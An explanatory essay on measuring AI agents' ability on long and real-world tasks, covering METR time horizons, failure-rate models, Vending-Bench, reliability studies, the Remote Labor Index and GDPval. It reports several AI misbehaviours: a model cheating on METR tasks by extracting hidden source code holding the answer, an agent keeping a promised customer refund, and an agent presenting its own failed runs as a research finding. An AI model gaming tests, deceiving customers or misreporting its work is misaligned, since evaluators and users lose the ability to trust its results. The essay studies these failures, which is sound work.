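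The same arithmetic gives the number of steps an agent can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to half. This number is ln(0.5) / ln(*p*), where *p* is the accuracy per step. It is 69 at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that scores on short questions can seem to level off near 100% while the length of task an agent can finish keeps growing many times over.

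The calculation gives too low a chance of success when an agent can notice and repair its errors. A programmer whose code won't run, for example, sees an error message and tries again. If the 99% agent repairs nine errors out of ten, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) examined 31 failed runs by an agent based on GPT-4 and 32 by one based on a later model. The later agent was much more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating an action that had already failed. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information. For example, an agent that enters a wrong exchange rate near the top of a budget gets no error message, even though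 every total that depends on it will be wrong.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Nobody can count the steps in most real tasks, so METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, is the human working time at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The calculation has four steps:

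1. Time people on the tasks. The time a skilled person needs becomes the task's length, though METR has to estimate it for some tasks.
2. Run the agent. The model attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
3. Fit a falling S-shaped curve that predicts the model's success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. Read off the horizons. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

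The curve is

S(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. METR concentrates on the 50% horizon because it is the easiest to estimate. Measuring a 99% horizon would require a great many tasks, since the result would depend on one failure in a hundred.

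A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish its work in much less than 12 hours. The horizon also does not mean that the model can do half of everything an employee does in 12 hours, because the original tasks came from software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and a computer could score all of them.

### The trend up to 16 hours

The longest measured horizon grew from about one hour to at least 16 in little more than a year.

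| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 131 days since 2023. That month Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this guess already looked much too cautious, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

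Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally. METR has few very long tasks, and it has estimated more of their lengths than it has measured. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable, and The Decoder reports that only five of its 228 tasks were that long. Solving one more of those five raises a model's score on them by 20 percentage points.

The forum post *How to game the METR plot* argues that because METR assumes this shape of curve, a new model needs to solve only one more task to continue the trend. That is a good reason to ignore small differences between successive models, but a much weaker objection to growth from one hour to about 12 hours, which a model could not achieve by solving one extra task.

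The same proportional increase in the horizon also doesn't represent the same amount of progress at every length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates from the data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

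In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities are also becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, says progress remained exponential on some tasks but models were weaker where the work required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, for example, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The time a task takes a person therefore can't be the only thing that makes it hard for a model.

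### Runs that break the rules

A long task also gives a model more opportunities to cheat. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method. In June 2026, METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted these runs.

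| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

Excluding the runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the general trend and other test scores from OpenAI. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

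For someone who wants the work done, 11.3 hours is the most sensible of these figures, because a model that has copied the answer has not done the task. The figure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have succeeded without copying, and marking the attempt as a failure doesn't show whether it could have. Repeating the task under stricter supervision would give better evidence of ability than any way of scoring the first attempt.

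### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple reason why success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines as a radioactive element decays:

S(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The 50% horizon *h* is the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This is why an agent that can do one day's work may be unable to do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing two.

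The half-life also determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 90% and 99% horizons should be about a seventh and a seventieth of the 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours could therefore achieve 99% reliability only on tasks of about 10 minutes or less.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The prediction was much worse for Claude Opus 4.5. Its 50% horizon of 289 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. Some of that gap could also be noise. If the true 50% horizon were 109 minutes, the bottom of METR's interval, the model would predict 35 minutes. But Kwa and colleagues had already found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50%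 horizons, compared with about three times in Ord's model, so the model usually predicts 80% horizons that are too long.

Success on longer tasks is also higher than a constant failure rate would imply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. At a constant failure rate, they would succeed at 21% of tasks twice as long (46% squared), but they succeeded at 35%.

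People depart from the constant failure rate even more. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, their success would halve with each additional hour and a half, falling to about 0.4% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that this may be because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes, or because the figures mix people of different ability.

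By February 2026 Ord had abandoned the constant hazard rate. A hazard rate here is the chance that an agent that has got this far in a task will fail in the next minute. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's new conclusion that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on". If that were right, an agent that got through the first hour of a task would be less likely to fail in the second, and a supervisor could check its work closely at the start and then leave it alone.

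### What differences between tasks do to the curve

The curve can flatten in this way even if the agent's risk of failure never declines during a task. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task, but half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. The last column shows the predictions for a single constant failure rate, based on the result for one-hour tasks.

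| Length of task | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success on all tasks | Prediction from one constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 92% | 71% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 84% | 55% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 71% | 38% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% | 6% |

Nearly all the successes on long tasks are on easy ones, so the average success rate falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. On a hard task, the agent is as likely to fail in the second hour as in the first, so a supervisor would be wrong to relax after the first hour.

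Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper, and Zhao works out its implications. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's curve is compatible with a failure rate that stays constant or rises within every task. If the ratio is below a quarter, the curve is also compatible with a falling rate. Claude Opus 4.5's ratio was less than a tenth, so its curve is compatible with all three. Its 80% horizon of 27 minutes is evidence against one failure rate for all tasks, but it doesn't show how the risk of failure changes while the agent is working.

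Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of its tasks in monitoring training runs and 25% of those in writing code for running finished models. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about a quarter of METR's two-to-four-hour tasks but about half of its four-to-sixteen-hour tasks, by one forum commenter's reading of the results. The extra length is unlikely to have made the longer tasks easier, so they probably differed in other ways.

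Zhao's solution is to run each task more than once. In the table, the agent has a 25% chance of succeeding twice in a row on a hard one-hour task and an 84% chance on an easy one. The average is 55%, the same as its success rate on a single attempt at two-hour tasks. Two successes in a row are as likely as one success at twice the length whenever the failure rate is constant within each task and the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at every length. They are more likely if the failure rate rises during a task, and less likely if it falls.

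Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no clear evidence of a falling rate in any model. In an earlier release of the data, all five of the best models showed signs of a rising rate. In the newer release, three of the five models he could test in the same way showed signs of a rising rate. When he used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten best models showed these signs.

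This preprint has one author, who says that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and that he checked it. The test also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the mix of tasks doesn't change with length. Even if the result holds, the rate may seem to rise only because difficulty for a model grows faster than human working time. METR never measured the same task at two lengths. A researcher could settle the question by cutting one long task off at several points and running each version many times.

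### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues built a task that was hard only because it was long, so they could watch every step. They gave the model a list of words, each paired with a number. At each turn they named some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. It didn't need any knowledge or plan of its own. Even models that did the first steps perfectly became less accurate per turn as the run went on.

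The length of the record might itself have caused errors, so the researchers kept it the same and replaced a chosen proportion of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the record contained, the more likely the model was to get the next answer wrong. A language model has learned to continue a text the way it began, whereas a person who sees three mistakes in her column of figures usually slows down.

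Larger models were just as prone to this. Models that reason at length before each answer mostly avoided it, and the best of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. Most frontier models now reason this way, so the experiment is better evidence about a type of error than about how often current systems make it. It also suggests that removing failed attempts from the record before continuing could help agents that still make this error.

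### Instructions that arrive over several turns

A model can also start going wrong before it has all its instructions. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues took complete instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving a word problem and split them into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. When the researchers listed all the pieces in one message, the models did almost as well as with the original wording, so splitting the text did not itself cause the drop.

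The researchers ran each task repeatedly and compared the models' better and worse runs. Performance in the good runs, measured at the 90th percentile, fell by only about 15%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models could usually still do the task, but they often answered too early, filled in missing information with assumptions, and kept those assumptions even after the user supplied the facts.

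A real user might have objected sooner than the simulated one did. Once she knows everything she wants, she can also avoid most of the loss by putting it all in one message in a new conversation. That doesn't help an agent whose task changes while it works, such as when a client moves a deadline after the agent has booked the venue.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, a 2026 study by Laban, Tobias Schnabel and Jennifer Neville, tested longer chains of instructions by having 19 models repeatedly edit documents from 52 professional fields. By the end, even the strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. Even a loss of 1.5% of a document's content at each edit adds up to about 26% after 20 edits, and a user who checks only the paragraph she asked about may never notice.

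### Running a vending machine for months

Vending-Bench, published in 2025 by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, gives an agent a very long series of easy steps. The agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine. It orders stock from suppliers by email, fills the machine, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished its five runs with an average of about $2,200 in cash and inventory, while the one person who tried the test finished with $844. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with. All the models had runs that broke down, often after a small error such as treating an order as delivered before it had arrived. In one run, Claude treated the business as closed and, when the daily fee was still charged, tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime. The breakdowns did not cluster around the point when the agent's context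 filled up, so running out of context does not explain them.

Later models kept the business going for longer. A second version of the test lasts a simulated year, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Running the business for a full year is a real improvement over the earlier failure that ended in calling the FBI, but earning about an eighth of what the business could make would still be poor performance for a human shopkeeper.

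The final balance also doesn't show how the agent earned the money. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise the balance, so keeping the money improved its result. An owner who wanted to know how the agent treated customers would also have to read its emails.

### Success on average and success every time

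Averages can hide inconsistency on short tasks too, just as an average of $2,200 can hide a worst run of $476. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of their runs, so a benchmark that reports only the average gives them the same score. The first fails at random, so its chance of succeeding eight times in a row on the same task is 0.9^8, or 43%. The second always fails at the same tenth of the tasks and always succeeds at the rest, so it passes 90% of the tasks all eight times.

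Users need different precautions for random failures and fixed ones. Trying again can overcome a random failure, provided that someone can tell a good result from a bad one. With a 90% success rate, three independent attempts have a 99.9% chance of producing at least one success. Retrying doesn't help when a system always fails on the same tasks, but a user who finds out which tasks those are can give them to a person.

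Real agents are somewhere between these extremes. In 2024 Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers of a shop or an airline. GPT-4o succeeded at about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but it succeeded on all eight attempts at fewer than 25% of them. If its failures had been spread randomly across tasks, that second figure would have been only about 2%, so many of the failures must have been concentrated in particular tasks.

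METR's data show the same mixture in newer models. When an agent attempts a task several times, it often succeeds every time or fails every time. Nguyen and Fithian, cited by Zhao, found that this happened in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Alfredo Merlet Echavarría (2026) used these data to calculate how long a task can be for an agent to have an even chance of succeeding four times out of four. The ordinary horizon was, on average, 2.3 to 2.4 times as long. At that ratio, an agent with an ordinary horizon of 12 hours would have an even chance of four straight successes on a task of about five hours.

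*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, defines reliability as more than repeated success. It also includes whether an agent copes with small changes in wording or conditions, whether its stated confidence predicts its failures, and how much harm those failures do. The researchers tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. The newest systems of late 2026 were not tested and may do better. Measuring these qualities separately is still useful for those systems, because an accountant who rarely makes mistakes and knows which figures she is unsure of is easier to work with than one who is equally sure of everything.

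Repeating a flawed test doesn't correct its flaws. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes research in which agents' success rates on τ-bench's shop tasks changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which program played the customer. An agent could therefore look inconsistent from one test to the next because a different program was playing the customer. Perfect consistency can also be misleading. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in one airline-booking set that Caban mentions, and it would pass the same ones every time.

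## Checking test results against real work

Even when an agent passes the same test eight times out of eight, it does so under conditions that somebody arranged, so concluding that it can do real work requires separate evidence.

Psychologists look for such evidence by checking whether scores predict an outcome outside the test. A driving test, for example, should predict who has fewer crashes. Psychologists call this predictive criterion validity, and Caban applies the term to how AI systems perform once people are using them. Few benchmark makers run this check. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured the intended ability.

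### How to compare a score with an outcome

Anyone with a supply of past work can run the check in five steps:

1. Name the outcome that matters, such as a set of accounts that the client can file.
2. Draw a sample from the jobs that actually came in, including the dull and badly described ones.
3. Ask qualified people to judge the results without knowing whether a person or a machine produced them.
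4. Count the time people spend checking, repairing and redoing the machine's work.
5. Compare the result with what the test score predicted.

Suppose a model scores 85% on an accounting benchmark, and an accounting firm tries it on 100 past jobs. The judges accept 40 of its results, find 35 repairable and reject 25. The benchmark score was a poor forecast of acceptance, but the model may still be worth using. The average human time per job is

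*c* + *rR* + *fT*

where *c* is the time to check a result, *r* the share that need repair, *R* the time a repair takes, *f* the share that someone has to redo and *T* the time the job takes by hand. For two-hour jobs with 15 minutes of checking and 30-minute repairs, this comes to 15 + 10.5 + 30, or 55.5 minutes, so the model saves more than half the time. For 20-minute jobs with the same checking time and 10-minute repairs, it comes to 23.5 minutes, and the firm would do better without the model. The acceptance rate is 40% in both cases.

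Time spent fixing poor AI work is easy to overlook because it often falls on someone other than the person who used the AI. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of 1,150 American workers by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory. In it, 40% said that in the previous month they had received poor AI-made work that they or a colleague had to redo. The survey indicates how common the problem is, but it can't show AI's net effect, since people may not notice when a colleague's good work came from AI.

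### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) follows much of this procedure. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. Each comes with a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. One project is a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, and another is an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain". The projects took people a mean of 29 hours and a median of 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

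Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost all the AI work failed, so agreement would have been high even by chance. Two judges who each accepted one project in thirty at random would agree about 93.6% of the time. Caban found that 26 of 55 papers on testing agents reported no agreement figure that corrects for chance. Mazeika and colleagues also audited every piece of AI work that evaluators had marked as a success, which guards against false successes better than the agreement figure does.

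| Published | Best result for | Share of projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

In the first round, Manus succeeded on six of the 240 projects. Those six were worth $1,720, about 1.2% of the $143,991 that clients would have paid for all 240. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI agents' submissions and missing parts in 35.7%. Failures included an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The successes included separating a singer's voice from the music, designing logos and writing reports.

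The July results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5's score of 15.8% is about 38 of the 240 projects. If those projects are a random sample of similar work, the score has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so Fable 5 is very probably better than Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by only five projects, which could easily be luck.

Some of the rise since October 2025 is due to better conditions. The early agents had an hour for each project and lacked much of the relevant software. By July, each had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its work. Claude Opus 4.5 had most of those improvements and still scored only about 4%, so better software and more time were not enough on their own. The July agents all worked under broadly the same conditions, although Fable 5 had a budget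 of $150 per project instead of $50 because it costs more to run.

The evaluators know which work is the professional's, so prejudice against AI could lower the scores. The researchers also didn't hire a second freelancer for each project to see how often evaluators would judge the second freelancer's work at least as good as the first's. A competent human would probably score well below 100%, though surely far above 15.8%.

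The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge on older models until its acceptance rate matched the human rate of about 3%, but the judge was too lenient on newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch that, and agents still operate such software badly. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is good enough for comparing them, but a buyer who wants to know how often the work is acceptable still needs human evaluators.

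Projects that took people longer were no harder for the agents, so a time horizon would describe these results poorly. For example, agents fail at transcribing music, which a trained musician can do quickly.

### Professional tasks judged against experts

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives a far more favourable picture. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its tasks, based on their own work in 44 occupations. One task is to prepare a price quotation for medical equipment, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to the professionals in the first results.

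By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro was winning 60% of these comparisons and tying another 14%. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares this combined 74% with the best RLI score at the time, 4%, and with the best score on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law.

| | RLI | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Past freelance projects | Written by professionals, then made harder for AI | Written by professionals |
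| Usual product | Images, video, audio, 3D models | A written answer | Office documents |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Files supplied | Only what is needed | Many irrelevant ones too | Only what is needed |
| Judge | Experts | An AI with a checklist | Experts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

The contrast also appears within a single model. GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of the GDPval comparisons at its highest reasoning effort, while Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists it at 2.5% at medium effort. More effort might have raised its RLI score, but hardly by 68 points. Much of the gap must come from the kind of product required, because a language model produces documents far more readily than animations.

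The two sets of experts also answer different questions. GDPval's experts compare two pieces of work and can prefer one without thinking either is ready to send, while RLI's evaluators decide whether the client would accept the work. A GDPval score of 74% means that experts judged the model's work on self-contained office tasks to be at least as good as a professional's about three-quarters of the time, not that an employer could use 74% of the results as they are. An employer with similar tasks would still be wrong to dismiss that result because of RLI, which includes a lot of animation work.

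OpenAI has since moved to longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that in November the new Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, a follow-up that OpenAI runs internally. Without the score itself, a buyer can't judge how close the model is to a professional, and nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

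### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

Programming allows a more direct comparison, because the same piece of work can be scored automatically and judged by a person. In March 2026 METR published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code). The researchers asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes to three projects in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark whose faulty tests OpenAI had audited.

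Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also had them review human-written changes that their projects had adopted, to measure how often they would reject human work. They would have accepted only 68% of these changes. After METR corrected for this, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI's changes that passed the automatic tests.

The agents came from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may write tidier code. They also had one attempt each, while a human contributor usually gets feedback and tries again. METR therefore did not claim to have found a fundamental limit on the agents' abilities. A project that relied on the automatic score would still have misjudged how much finished work it was getting.

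Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked AI's effect on programming from coding activity through to software releases and downloads. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

Releases could grow much less than code output even if all the AI's code were excellent, because planning, reviewing and testing also take time. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work of a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The whole release then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of the former time, so a team can produce 30% more releases. Another possible explanation is that most of the extra code was worthless. To choose between the two, a researcher would need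 to know how many hours people spent repairing the code. The flat downloads don't show that the code was bad, since users may not want more software however well it works.

### Research and office work

Kirgis and colleagues tested less clearly defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

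Unpublished questions were a good choice because the models could not have read the answers. The authors were well qualified to judge, having spent months on the same problems, though they may also have expected answers to look like their own. The study shows that an agent can complete the technical work of a research project without producing research that specialists will accept, but two papers are too few to show how often that happens.

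Epoch AI ran a similar check, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). It gave models five kinds of task that its employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements on average, but on every task the work would still have needed revision or been sent back to its author.

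The 65% of requirements that the models met may have been the easier ones, so the models may have done less than 65% of the work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what those models could do. This error would have misled a reader who trusted the report, however many of the other requirements it met.

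The researchers had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. That was reasonable if they wanted to find out what remains to be automated, but it means that a total failure on the remaining tasks is partly a result of selection. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, met the employee standard in a later round. A top rank on the index therefore did not guarantee acceptable work in a single small organisation.

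### Half a million lines in eleven days

Agents have also completed real work much larger than any benchmark task. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In July 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, described how agents translated 535,496 lines of its code into another programming language in 11 days. One engineer supervised the work, which used about 50 agent workflows.

That is nearly 49,000 lines a day. At one second per line, reading a day's share would take 13.5 hours, so the supervisor cannot have relied mainly on reading. Work on this scale is possible only if machines can do most of the checking, and translation from one programming language to another is unusually well suited to automated checking. The new program should do what the old one did, so an engineer can run both on any input and compare the results. Bun already had a large collection of automated tests,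 and a compiler rejects many kinds of mistake within seconds. Different agents can also translate different files at the same time, and the old version remains available if the new one fails.

These conditions should not detract from the achievement. Programmers have wanted to move old systems to newer languages for decades but have put it off because it takes so much work, so a method that works only for such projects would still be extremely valuable. The port is also evidence against any general claim that agents fail on large jobs. But the agents did not have to decide what Bun should do, which would be most of the work of designing its successor.

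Sumner is not a neutral source, because he created Bun, which had been bought in December 2025 by Anthropic, a company that sells coding agents. Sceptics could check his account by comparing the rate of crashes and bug reports in the months before and after the change, which would show whether the tests missed anything important.

### What tests leave out

Clients and employers rarely write down everything they want. Epoch's researchers showed Fable 5.1 many examples of their graphics and asked for a new one, without specifying how much to leave out. It produced a chart crammed with information, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one. Transformer saw the same weakness in the first GDPval results, where models seemed to do worse in occupations that involve inferring what clients want but don't say.

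Even a clear request may depend on knowledge it doesn't include. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better on GDPval when the task came with more context, which suggests that they would do worse in an office where only a colleague knows that context. Brand and Burnham point out that none of the three benchmarks they reviewed places the work within a company's general policies or strategy. New employees also lack this knowledge, but they learn it by talking with colleagues.

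Sometimes nobody can say in advance what would count as success. Mazeika and colleagues had clients' original briefs and finished examples to guide them, but their checklists still failed to identify work that a client would accept. Success is even harder to define in research, because part of the job is to work out whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake, and GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment failed at that step.

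Benchmarks also become outdated as conditions change. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's tasks assume a date that has since passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model that can look up what happened has an easier job than the analyst who had to forecast it. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that freelance clients now want AI used on a wider range of projects and bundle tasks differently than before. Most of the RLI projects with known dates came from the five years before the benchmark, so a score on them may be a poor guide to what clients will pay for next year.

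The RLI leaves out work that requires a client or a team, such as tutoring and project management. When researchers do include a customer in a test, they usually simulate one. Caban describes a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated customers asked more questions and were more polite. Tests with them overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Agents also did consistently worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, and a company testing only with simulated customers could easily miss this difference.

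### Slow adoption or lack of ability

Optimists object that AI may be able to do the work but firms are slow to let it. Lawyers have to approve contracts, managers worry about confidential files, and staff need time to learn new habits. Factories likewise took decades to reorganise around the electric motor, and the motors were not the cause of the delay.

This is a good reason not to judge a model's ability from national productivity figures. It does not explain the RLI results, because evaluators rejected 84% of Fable 5's projects without any firm having to adopt the model. It also does not fit Epoch, which was trying to automate its own work. When a model became good enough at basic charts, Epoch began using it for part of that step in its daily work.

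The two explanations lead to different expectations, and a firm can check them:

| Measurement | If adoption is slow | If the model lacks the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Blind acceptance of its work on the firm's own tasks | High | Low |
| Human time saved in a trial, after checking and repairs | Large | Small or negative |
| Output of teams that already use it heavily | Well above that of similar teams | About the same |
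| What firms do after a thorough trial | Extend its use | Restrict or drop it |

Comparing teams can mislead because enthusiastic users may have been more productive to begin with. A firm can avoid this by choosing at random which teams get the tool first. Demirer and colleagues' results are a reminder that heavy use can also produce modest gains, even when the tool works well and programmers are willing to use it. If planning and review take up most of the working day, even a perfect coding tool will save only part of it.

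The answer may also differ between tasks in the same office. A firm that still draws basic charts by hand may be slow to adopt a tool that works, yet right to keep a person in charge of experiments. For a first answer, it would be enough to test AI on fifty past jobs of each kind, have a few experienced judges assess the results, and record the hours spent correcting them. The firm could do this before changing how anyone works.
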